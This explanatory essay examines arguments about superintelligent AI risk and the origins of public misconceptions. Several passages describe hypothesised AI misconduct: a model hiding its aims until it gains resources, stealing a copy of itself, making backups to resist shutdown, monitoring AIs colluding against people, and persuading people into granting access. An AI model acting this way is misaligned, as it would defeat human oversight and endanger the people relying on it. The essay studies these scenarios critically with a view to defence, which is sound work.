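6. No defence could prevent this, so everyone will die. This requires near-unlimited ability, or at least an advantage so large that human preparations make no difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to fail because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and engineers cannot read its goals from those numbers. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* also rejects the comparison, but says AI will still probably kill or disempower everyone unless people specifically design it not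 to.

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's term for the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of making paperclips could both benefit from more computers.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about whether a superintelligent machine would win a conflict with humans. Arguments that it would win often assume it has nearly unlimited ability, but weaker assumptions would also support that conclusion.

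| Claim that needs near-unlimited ability | Weaker claim that could be enough |
|---|---|
| It foresees every countermeasure | It finds a gap in the defences people actually have |
| It can persuade anyone of anything | It persuades or pays enough people to get the access it needs |
| It invents decisive technology at the first try | It develops a powerful weapon through trial and error before anyone stops it |

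Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that a superintelligence would know all of biochemistry. They expect it to run simulations, learn as much as possible from existing data and design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but he doubts that it would make the book's most dramatic invention, microscopic self-copying factories, easy to develop, especially for a machine only moderately smarter than people.

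The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a common reply to such doubts, which is that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could not imagine ladders, arrows or helicopters. Some people can already do things that look impossible to others. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. These examples are good reasons not to feel safe just because nobody can think of a way for a machine to win, but they are not evidence that any particular invention is possible, or that a machine could make it without years of experiments.

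### Winning without foreseeing every move

Chess shows how an advantage can be enough. The program Stockfish has a rating of 3545, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, while the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, has 2839. The standard formula for the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the difference in rating. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With D = 706, the result is about 0.017, so Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. This is only approximate because computers and people rarely play in the same rated competitions.

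Magnus Carlsen could be almost certain of losing to the chess program Stockfish without being able to predict how. If he could predict all of Stockfish's moves, he could play as well as Stockfish. Stockfish can also win without predicting exactly what he will play.

Stockfish is also far from perfect. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero decisively beat it in 2017 after less than 24 hours of training. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* says that people can solve some very long chess puzzles that computers can't.

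Starting with more pieces can make up for weaker play. In an informal experiment, an amateur rated about 1,100 played Stockfish, which was equally skilled in every game but started without some of its pieces. He won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without its two bishops, and 90% when it started without its queen.

Understanding AI objects to the comparison because the world isn't a giant chess game. People would start a conflict with a large material advantage, since they would control the power stations, chip factories and armies. But chess players can see the whole board, whereas a machine might hide its aims until it had gained more resources. People might also give it those resources, because a capable machine would be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. Their comparison doesn't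 require unlimited ability, since a modern army isn't omniscient, but it does assume that the machine would already have something like modern weapons when the fighting started.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

Even a program without general intelligence can be dangerous, so some people are wrong to reason that a superintelligence would be safe because it could not be omniscient. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI program designed to discover medicines. It generated thousands of designs for potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The researchers did not make the substances, which would have required further skill and equipment.

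A machine can also compensate for an unreliable method by using it repeatedly. Suppose each attempt to break into a computer network has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that resistance would be useless because a superintelligence would be smarter than people. If a machine's plan has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance of working (0.9¹⁰). The machine would do better if it could recover from failures, but it might not get another chance if people shut it down after its first mistake. Defenders can therefore improve their odds by adding obstacles and by making failed attempts easier to notice.

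Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic before it becomes a true superintelligence. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and laboratories could block several of these steps. He also finds the people in the story implausibly careless, since Sable's developers do no real safety testing even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Sable's success therefore depends partly on human mistakes.

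Kraus suggests that people could use other AI systems to watch for signs of scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those systems might work together against humanity, since nobody would know how to control them either. Their reply depends on the disputed claim that developers cannot control their systems, but it does not require any machine to be all-powerful.

### A measured case: persuasion

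Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have measured AI systems against human experts under similar conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

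The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later received coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
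| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

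The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from writing more, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

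These results are superhuman, but they fall far short of an ability to persuade anyone of anything. Just under half (48%) of the people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

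Hackenburg and colleagues write that superlative persuasive ability "does not imply limitless reach". An AI still has to reach people and hold their attention, and participants in the study had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. But a manipulator might need only a few people to act once, so victims would not always be protected by the effect fading. The experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade an engineer to break a security rule. The study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models might do better. The tie under restricted conditions is evidence that a simple limit can remove a superhuman advantage, at least where people can impose it.

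### The god scenario

Wulfsohn, writing for AI Impacts in 2018, used "god scenario" to mean the sudden arrival of a superintelligence with complete power over humanity. He considered it a real possibility that people should prepare for, but he warned that its emotional appeal could crowd out other possibilities, as it had in his own thinking. He had no evidence that it had led AI safety researchers to make bad decisions.

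He also worried that the god scenario, which many people find bizarre or off-putting, could cause a rift between them and AI safety researchers and make it harder for politicians to support safety work. But he acknowledged that the same idea had drawn him and others into the field.

In replies to readers, Wulfsohn described futures without a godlike machine. AI might improve slowly enough that no single system could dominate. He worried most about a future in which people kept control of AI, several world powers obtained it at about the same time, and humanity's existing problems remained. One reader suggested that robot weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence before any godlike machine existed. People who treat the god scenario as the whole of AI risk may overlook these possibilities, whether they believe in the scenario or reject it.

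Some critics argue that serious harm is more likely to come from ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed or misuse, combined with more limited AI. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing these failings would reduce many risks. They do not think this makes research on superintelligence unnecessary, because people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also find little evidence for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Even if such talk did divert attention, that would not show that the risk of extinction is small.

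### Evil, consciousness and robot bodies

Other misconceptions make the danger look smaller than it might be or misrepresent what it is. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticizes news stories illustrated with armed robots for combining three of them: that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious, evil and robotic.

A driverless car can run someone over whether or not it is conscious, and a machine can harm people without hating them. The institute compares humanity to ants living where people want to build a hydroelectric dam. The builders have nothing against ants, but the dam would destroy the anthill. A machine can also have a goal without having feelings about it. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the practical sense that it keeps steering towards its target.

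As for robots, the institute argues that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could pay or trick people into working for it. This is a good reply to anyone who feels safe because computers can't act physically. But the institute also suggests that such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop "weapons we cannot even understand", which is much more than it needs to claim to correct the myth. Human helpers would still need materials, equipment and time.

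Part of the list is now out of date. The institute also calls it a myth that people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only a few years away, because most of them expected it to take decades. Some of them now expect major changes much sooner. Clark, for example, gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

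Some critics think a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also know better than to do so. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It relies on the difference between understanding a value and sharing it. A skilled fraudster, for example, may understand what the victim wants without sharing that aim. The Future of Life Institute assumes the thesis when it writes that a superintelligence is by definition good at attaining its goals, "whatever they may be".

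Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is plausible if intelligence means only skill at achieving given goals. But a machine that could take control from humanity would presumably need a more general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its own goals. If so, proponents of the argument cannot assume that the machine would keep pursuing a foolish or terrible goal.

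Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that a machine might examine its goals and still keep them, because it would judge them by the values it already had. Nobody has shown that reflection leads every possible mind to care about people. The case for AI risk also doesn't need the full thesis, only the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee good values. Müller and Cannon's objection is still serious, and whether intelligence tends to improve values is disputed. But the thesis only allows for bad values, and it is a misconception that it predicts them.

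### The off switch

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people could avoid the threat of an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer by not building one.

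People can switch off a computer they control, but this removes the danger only if they notice the problem in time, agree to act and reach every copy of the system. They must also be able to manage without it. A hospital or power grid that depended on an AI might be unable to shut it down quickly without endangering people.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to shut it down and prepare for them, for example by making backups in many places. This overstates how sure we can be of the machine's foresight. An off switch might fail even without such foresight, since computer worms have spread copies of themselves for decades without any intelligence. Spreading this way would be harder for a large AI model, because it needs powerful chips to run and its owners might notice the extra use. But noticing can take time. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging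 Face, OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents as the likely source.

Another argument for relying on the off switch is that a machine would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would therefore protect those people. The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the related point that a machine that had to trick or bribe people would still be vulnerable. This is true as long as the machine depends on people. That dependence gives it a reason to cooperate for now, but also a reason to become less dependent.

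Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping a dangerous system before they build it than afterwards. People would still have to recognise the danger in advance and prevent every competing developer from going ahead, which makes Pinker's advice not to build such a system hard to follow, even though it is sound.

### What AI experts believe

AI experts are divided on these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

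Thirty-five percent of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. About half expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Although 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

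Many respondents did not know the main concepts of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey cannot establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample were both familiar with the concepts and unusually concerned, which would produce some of the link between familiarity and concern. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Respondents'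 opinions hardly changed after Field asked them to read one of four short texts, three of which were about the dangers of advanced technology.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments about existential risk. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the AI models may have misclassified some of the disagreements. Still, the results suggest that the two sides differ mainly about how AI will develop and whether people can control it.

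Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. He imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single error, and that humanity might not survive the first failure. His argument depends on people being unable to recover from failures, not on the machine being omniscient. LeCun expects people could recover with the help of other AI systems.

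## Where exaggerated beliefs about AI come from

Many people have a clear picture of what a superintelligent machine would be like, though most have never read Bostrom or his critics. Much of that picture comes from stories told long before anyone could build a computer. People also draw conclusions from what they see chatbots do, often without knowing how chatbots work, and they hear claims from companies, campaigners and journalists. The evidence that these influences cause exaggerated beliefs is uneven, and much of it shows only correlation.

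### Stories about thinking machines

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops on how people imagine AI. More than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others took part. Their report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, traces the idea of intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices.

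The idea of a machine that knows everything appears in medieval legend. According to rumour, the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories end badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head. Rebellion became a standard plot later. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", has artificial workers who rise up and destroy their masters.

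*The Terminator* (1984) adds the idea that an AI could turn against humanity almost instantly. A soldier from the future explains that a military computer network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided their fate "in a microsecond". The network has a single will and needs no experiments, and the film leaves out nearly every step that would take time.

So many stories look like this for practical reasons. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a world in which nothing goes wrong. Studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes, and actors are easier to film than software, which helps explain why fictional AI so often has a human body. Realistic delays, such as waiting eight months for laboratory results, would also make an AI villain less dramatic.

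Fiction also includes benevolent AI, such as the machines that govern a whole society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat from Japanese fiction who is a friend to people. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) needed nine characteristics to classify 115 fictional AI systems. They deliberately chose a varied set, so their sample cannot show which kind of machine most audiences see.

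### Whether fiction changes what people believe

It is much easier to find omniscient machines in fiction than to show that they influence anyone's beliefs. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported a pre-ChatGPT survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots.

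The researchers also presented eight hopes and fears about AI, including that it "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-four per cent of respondents had come across this idea, 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. The statement is too vague to show how many people expected an all-knowing machine, because someone could agree with it while thinking only of computers that outperform people at most jobs.

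Only 14 people mentioned fiction when asked what AI was. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered these mentions too few to draw conclusions from. The number is also a poor guide to fiction's influence, because people weren't asked where they had learned about AI.

People may also associate AI with robots because they can picture a robot, whereas the software that recommends a film is invisible. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* describes a Polish survey in which respondents, when asked for examples of AI, most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car. It also cites research in which 90% of respondents knew that voice assistants use AI, but only one in three associated AI with online shopping, video streaming and social media.

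Some people name films as the source of their beliefs about AI. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group member who probably first learned about AI "from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger" and came away with the impression that it belonged to "a fantasy world". One comment proves little, but it suggests that a film about an all-powerful machine can make viewers think either that AI is dangerous or that the danger is make-believe. People who worry about science fiction can overlook the second effect.

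*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) used focus groups and a survey with 1,222 responses in the United States, and found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. This is a correlation, so the influence could run in either direction. Watching films about hostile machines might make people expect such machines, or people who already expect them might find the films more realistic.

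Experiments can test whether fiction changes people's beliefs by exposing some participants to it and comparing them with others. Political scientists describing one such experiment for Good Authority noted that researchers had hardly tested whether fiction changes political views, and called the answers "more complicated" than usually assumed. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, likewise concludes that fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI but that its effect on non-experts depends strongly on context. Fiction is therefore a plausible source of details in the popular image of AI, such as the sudden awakening, but nobody knows how much of the belief it explains.

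### Judging machines by human standards

A person who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because people usually learn the arithmetic first. The same inference is unreliable for AI, which can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks they find easy, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of strange intelligence would predict.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics, literature and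 logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not change what they expected on an arithmetic question. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's expectations. They also trained a small language model to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that had changed most people's expectations and one that had not, the model ranked the first as the more likely to do so about 81% of the time.

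Many of the inferences were sensible but wrong. Participants who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem. Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, got the economics right but the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked who was playing which position in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It correctly identified what the philosopher David Hume had said about the basis of morality, but failed to identify which of two short stories described an obviously immoral act.

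This kind of mistake can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to ask it only arithmetic questions. The second can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If each user splits their questions equally among the subjects they trust the model with, the first model answers every question correctly and the second gets a third of them wrong.

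To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's performance. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the probability a person gives to a correct answer. The number α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. Someone who expects success with 80% confidence scores 0.8 if the model is right and 0.2α if it is wrong. A high α suits a user who faces serious harm from a mistake and will rely on the model only when almost certain it is right. The researchers rescaled the average so that perfect expectations would score 1.

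| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca, a small model | Llama 2, largest version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models in the study, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes had minor consequences. It matched them worst when mistakes had very serious consequences, because its successes led people to expect too much of it.

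That reversal is interesting but not very firm, because at the strictest setting GPT-4 trailed Alpaca by only 0.013, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations in this part of the study were also predictions from the small language model, not answers from people who had used GPT-4. Later models are much more capable, so the ranking in the table is out of date. People may well still generalise from one answer to another, but this needs testing with current models.

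*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tended to overestimate how well AI systems would do compared with themselves. They also expected a system that was good at one task to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

Together the two studies offer better evidence than the surveys about fiction, because the researchers controlled what participants saw and recorded how their expectations changed. Neither study tested beliefs about superintelligence, but the same inference could lead to exaggerated beliefs about it. For example, OpenAI claims that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which almost no human could do. Someone who assumes that abilities come in a fixed order of difficulty might conclude that such a system can already do nearly everything else, and that its successor will have no limits.

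Judging an AI's overall ability from a few answers can also make people expect too little. Vafa and colleagues' model predicted a 46% chance that people would change their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one of its examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected people's confidence that the AI could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer reduced it. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may therefore dismiss it as stupid, even if it can find a flaw in a bank's security.

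### Not knowing how chatbots work

Most people who use a chatbot cannot see where its answers come from. The Searchlight Institute, an American policy organisation, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults about this in August 2025. Mishra (2026) analysed their public data in *How do people think AI works?*. When asked what chatbots do, 86% correctly chose the answer that they write and answer questions with text.

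Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% of survey respondents said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer scored as correct, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, while 33% said programmers wrote rules for it.

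Using chatbots did not seem to help people understand them. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer about how chatbots respond and 44% chose the database answer. Only about half of all respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI makes things up. The share was 52% among non-users and 49% among users, but this difference may be due to chance, since the margin of error for the whole sample was 3.2 points.

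Mishra argues that people who imagine chatbots retrieving answers from a database are likely to trust them too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. The belief also implies that a machine with a big enough database would be omniscient. If every question already had an exact answer in storage, the machine would never need to run an experiment or choose between theories that fit the same data. But the figures Mishra reports do not show that people with this belief trusted chatbots more, so the effect on trust remains a hypothesis.

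The belief that AI only looks up answers or follows a script can also lead people to underestimate it, because a machine limited to that could not write a new program or plan an attack on a computer network. The belief is partly right, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, but they still compose the reply themselves and can get it wrong.

Exaggerated beliefs about AI come partly from vocabulary. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people in the United States and India had no clear words for what chatbots do with information, so they used words for what humans do, such as "thinking" and "reading". This is a natural way to talk, and researchers do it too, but it can mislead people into assuming that the machine reads as a person does, and so understands and remembers every page.

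In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), many respondents knew that AI can translate and recommend products, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns on AI risk and decided which answers were correct, so its interests may have influenced the choice of questions. Even so, the result suggests that people who know little about AI do not always exaggerate what it can do.

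### Magic and awe

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies, including a comparison of 27 countries, that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Students who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge, for example, were more willing to use AI for their assignments. The researchers had first asked several groups to predict the result. In the largest group, 64% of 301 people predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

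The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They give the example of a program that predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may suppose that the program has a sense of humour and be amazed. Someone who knows more will recognise that it can match patterns in earlier jokes without finding anything funny.

One of the seven studies varied the kind of task. People with less knowledge were keener than people with more knowledge to let AI do tasks that seemed to require human qualities such as humour or emotion. The pattern reversed for other tasks. This fits the explanation well, but the researchers measured participants' knowledge and did not try to change it, so another difference between the groups could account for part of the result.

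Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI generally considered it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. People who knew less were more impressed by AI even though they thought it could do less, so the study doesn't prove that ignorance makes people overrate AI. Someone who calls AI magical is surprised by how it does something, but may not believe that it can do everything. The study therefore helps explain why the idea of an all-powerful machine appeals to people emotionally, but it is less useful for explaining why they believe in one.

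### Religious language

People have long described impressive machines in religious terms. In the first century CE, Hero of Alexandria wrote about mechanical devices that would make temple visitors believe they were seeing acts of the gods. According to the workshop report, the moral of the bronze-head legends is that mortals should not have such divine power. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people depend completely on a vast machine and worship it until it breaks down. Tully and colleagues mention *The Matrix*, in which the ruling AI has "godlike control over reality".

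Religious language also appears in discussions of AI risk, as in Wulfsohn's "god scenario" and the phrase "god-like AI". A writer may use such a phrase to mean only that a machine would be extremely powerful. But in the religions most English-speaking readers know best, God is all-knowing as well as all-powerful and acts with a single will. Readers can easily assume that the machine would have all of these attributes, although each would need its own evidence.

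This explanation makes sense, but there is little evidence to test it with. Examples from literature show that the comparison is old and widespread, but not that it has persuaded anyone that a machine could be omniscient. People who already believe in an all-powerful machine may find religious words the best way to describe it. The closest evidence comes from Tully and colleagues, who found that seeing AI as magical led to more interest in using it and more awe, which people typically feel when something exceeds their understanding. However, they studied consumers' choices, not beliefs about superintelligence.

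### Companies and campaigners

Since 2025, Meta and OpenAI have both publicly promised to build superintelligence. Such promises can encourage exaggerated beliefs even if the companies never claim that it would be omniscient. When leading AI developers describe superintelligence as a product they are working on, people may assume that it is close and certain to arrive, and base their idea of its abilities on films.

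Companies have a commercial reason to make AI sound impressive. Tully and colleagues advise businesses to consider aiming AI products at people who know less about AI and emphasising how magical the products seem. They add that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that emphasising the magic may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

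Companies do not necessarily act on their incentives. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose people who knew more about AI. Company leaders also do not always exaggerate. Amodei, for example, rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days.

Promises of this kind can damage trust when they fail. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy agency, said that nuclear power would produce electricity "too cheap to meter". People were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later. The workshop report uses the case to warn AI developers that overpromising can contribute to inflated expectations, and that public confidence may suffer when those expectations aren't met. Disappointed people might then dismiss well-founded warnings along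 with the hype.

Campaigners who warn about superintelligence need people to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, and a vivid story does this better than a list of conditions. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a danger is not necessarily the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about.

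Stories about superintelligence can lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Readers of Yudkowsky's falling-apple example can easily remember only that a machine could discover general relativity from three frames of video. He claimed that a superintelligence would be considering the theory as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

Warnings and promises about AI sometimes come from the same people. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that people would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. The headline combined the question of whether people were taking AI seriously enough with a reference to *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist whose mind becomes a superintelligent machine. Readers therefore encountered the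 article's serious argument alongside a Hollywood version of the idea.

### Press coverage

Journalists often choose the pictures and comparisons that accompany claims about AI. According to the Royal Society, many British print and online outlets illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. Outlets that depend on advertising have a reason to prefer familiar and sensational images, and journalists working to a deadline can find them quickly.

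Some campaigners dislike the use of Terminator imagery in coverage of AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objected that people came to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real AI systems have no malice. She was speaking from memory, so "every" should not be taken as an exact count.

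*Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a pilot study, reports interviews with ten researchers who build AI systems in the United Kingdom and eight in Canada. Nine of the British researchers and four of the Canadians said that public portrayals often exaggerated what AI could do. One complained that journalists reported on AI as though it came "from the films". The study also analysed a small number of newspaper articles, few of them Canadian. All the interviewees worked on health, so they may have judged the coverage by the modest tools they used themselves. Reporters covering the most advanced systems could have had better grounds for strong claims.

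None of this measures how coverage affects readers. In the British survey, 39% of people with lower incomes and less education had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 47% of better-off and more educated respondents. Cave and colleagues had expected the first group to know the idea well, because tabloids often use pictures of the Terminator even with harmless news about AI. The finding does not fit a simple account of newspapers spreading the idea of a machine takeover.

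## What the public expects and what changes its view of the risk

In autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they were worried about AI, and a majority saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. The polls followed the July attack on Hugging Face and, in September, public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone. They measure how worried people are fairly well but reveal much less about what people think a superintelligent machine could do, so it is hard to tell how much of the worry rests on misconceptions.

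### The polls of autumn 2026

Politico and the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico added up the three groups, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". However, the mildest of the three answers was the most common, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger ones.

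Such details are easily lost when a poll is reported abroad. In Turkey, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reported that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 considered the risk "average". In Blaze Media's figures, about 70% is the share of Harris voters who chose any of the three answers, including "almost certainly". Among Trump voters, the total was about 60%. The two groups differed more over whether to pause AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted. Among all respondents, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.

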